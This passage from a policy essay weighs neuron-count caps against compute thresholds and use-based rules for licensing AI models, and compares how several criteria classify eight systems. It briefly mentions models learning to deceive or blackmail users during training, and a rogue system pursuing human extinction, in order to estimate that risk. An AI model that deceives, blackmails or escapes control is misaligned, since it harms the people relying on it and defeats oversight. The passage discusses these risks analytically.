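The comparison works less well for risks that arise before anyone uses a model. A motor does nothing until somebody connects it to a machine, but a thief could copy a model from the developer's servers during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, may develop during training, and that users could rarely detect them. A duty on users would therefore do little to protect them from a model that might blackmail them.

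Ng considers such risks very small. In a calculation he calls hypothetical, he gives a chance of less than one in 1,000 that a leading system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, one in 100 that other systems fail to stop it, and one in 100 that it gains the means to succeed. The product is one in 10 million over a century. The result is very sensitive to these inputs. Someone who put each step at one in ten would get one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times as high. People who start from such different numbers will not agree on whether to license models before anyone uses them.

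Rules on use can also be a heavy burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered in early 2025. It would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. On a literal reading, a business might have needed an assessment to post a job advert on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. A neuron cap requires paperwork from far fewer people, because it places no obligations on those who only use a licensed model.

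### A neuron count as one criterion among several

A law could use a neuron count alongside other measures, as the EU AI Act already does with parameter counts. Miotti's treaty would let countries add criteria such as parameter count to their own rules.

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP misclassifies one of the eight systems, ESM3, which it wrongly covers. Adding a cap of 10 million neurons increases the number of errors. If a system needs a licence only when it exceeds both limits, the law correctly exempts ESM3 but misses three general models. If exceeding either limit is enough, the law wrongly covers both ESM3 and NLLB-200. The Commission's condition that a model must generate language, images or video is more useful. Added to the compute threshold alone, it exempts ESM3 and leaves no errors among the eight.

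Heim and Koessler explain that a model's size adds little information beyond its training compute, because developers try to balance size against the amount of training data. For a given architecture, training compute therefore implies roughly how many parameters the model has and, if its proportions are fixed, how many neurons. The exceptions are models with unusual shapes or far more data than usual, for which the neuron count is often more misleading than compute.

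A regulator might still have reason to collect the neuron count. Heim and Koessler recommend calculating training compute from a model's architecture and the amount of training data, so a regulator would need the number and width of the model's layers anyway. It could calculate the neuron count from the same form and track how the count changes as designs change, without attaching any duty to it.

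Together, the neuron count and the parameter count could help an inspector identify an unfamiliar model. DLRM has about 6.5 million parameters per neuron, compared with about 37,000 in GPT-3. This high ratio suggests that DLRM consists mostly of look-up tables. An inspector who knew only the parameter count might mistake it for a large language model.
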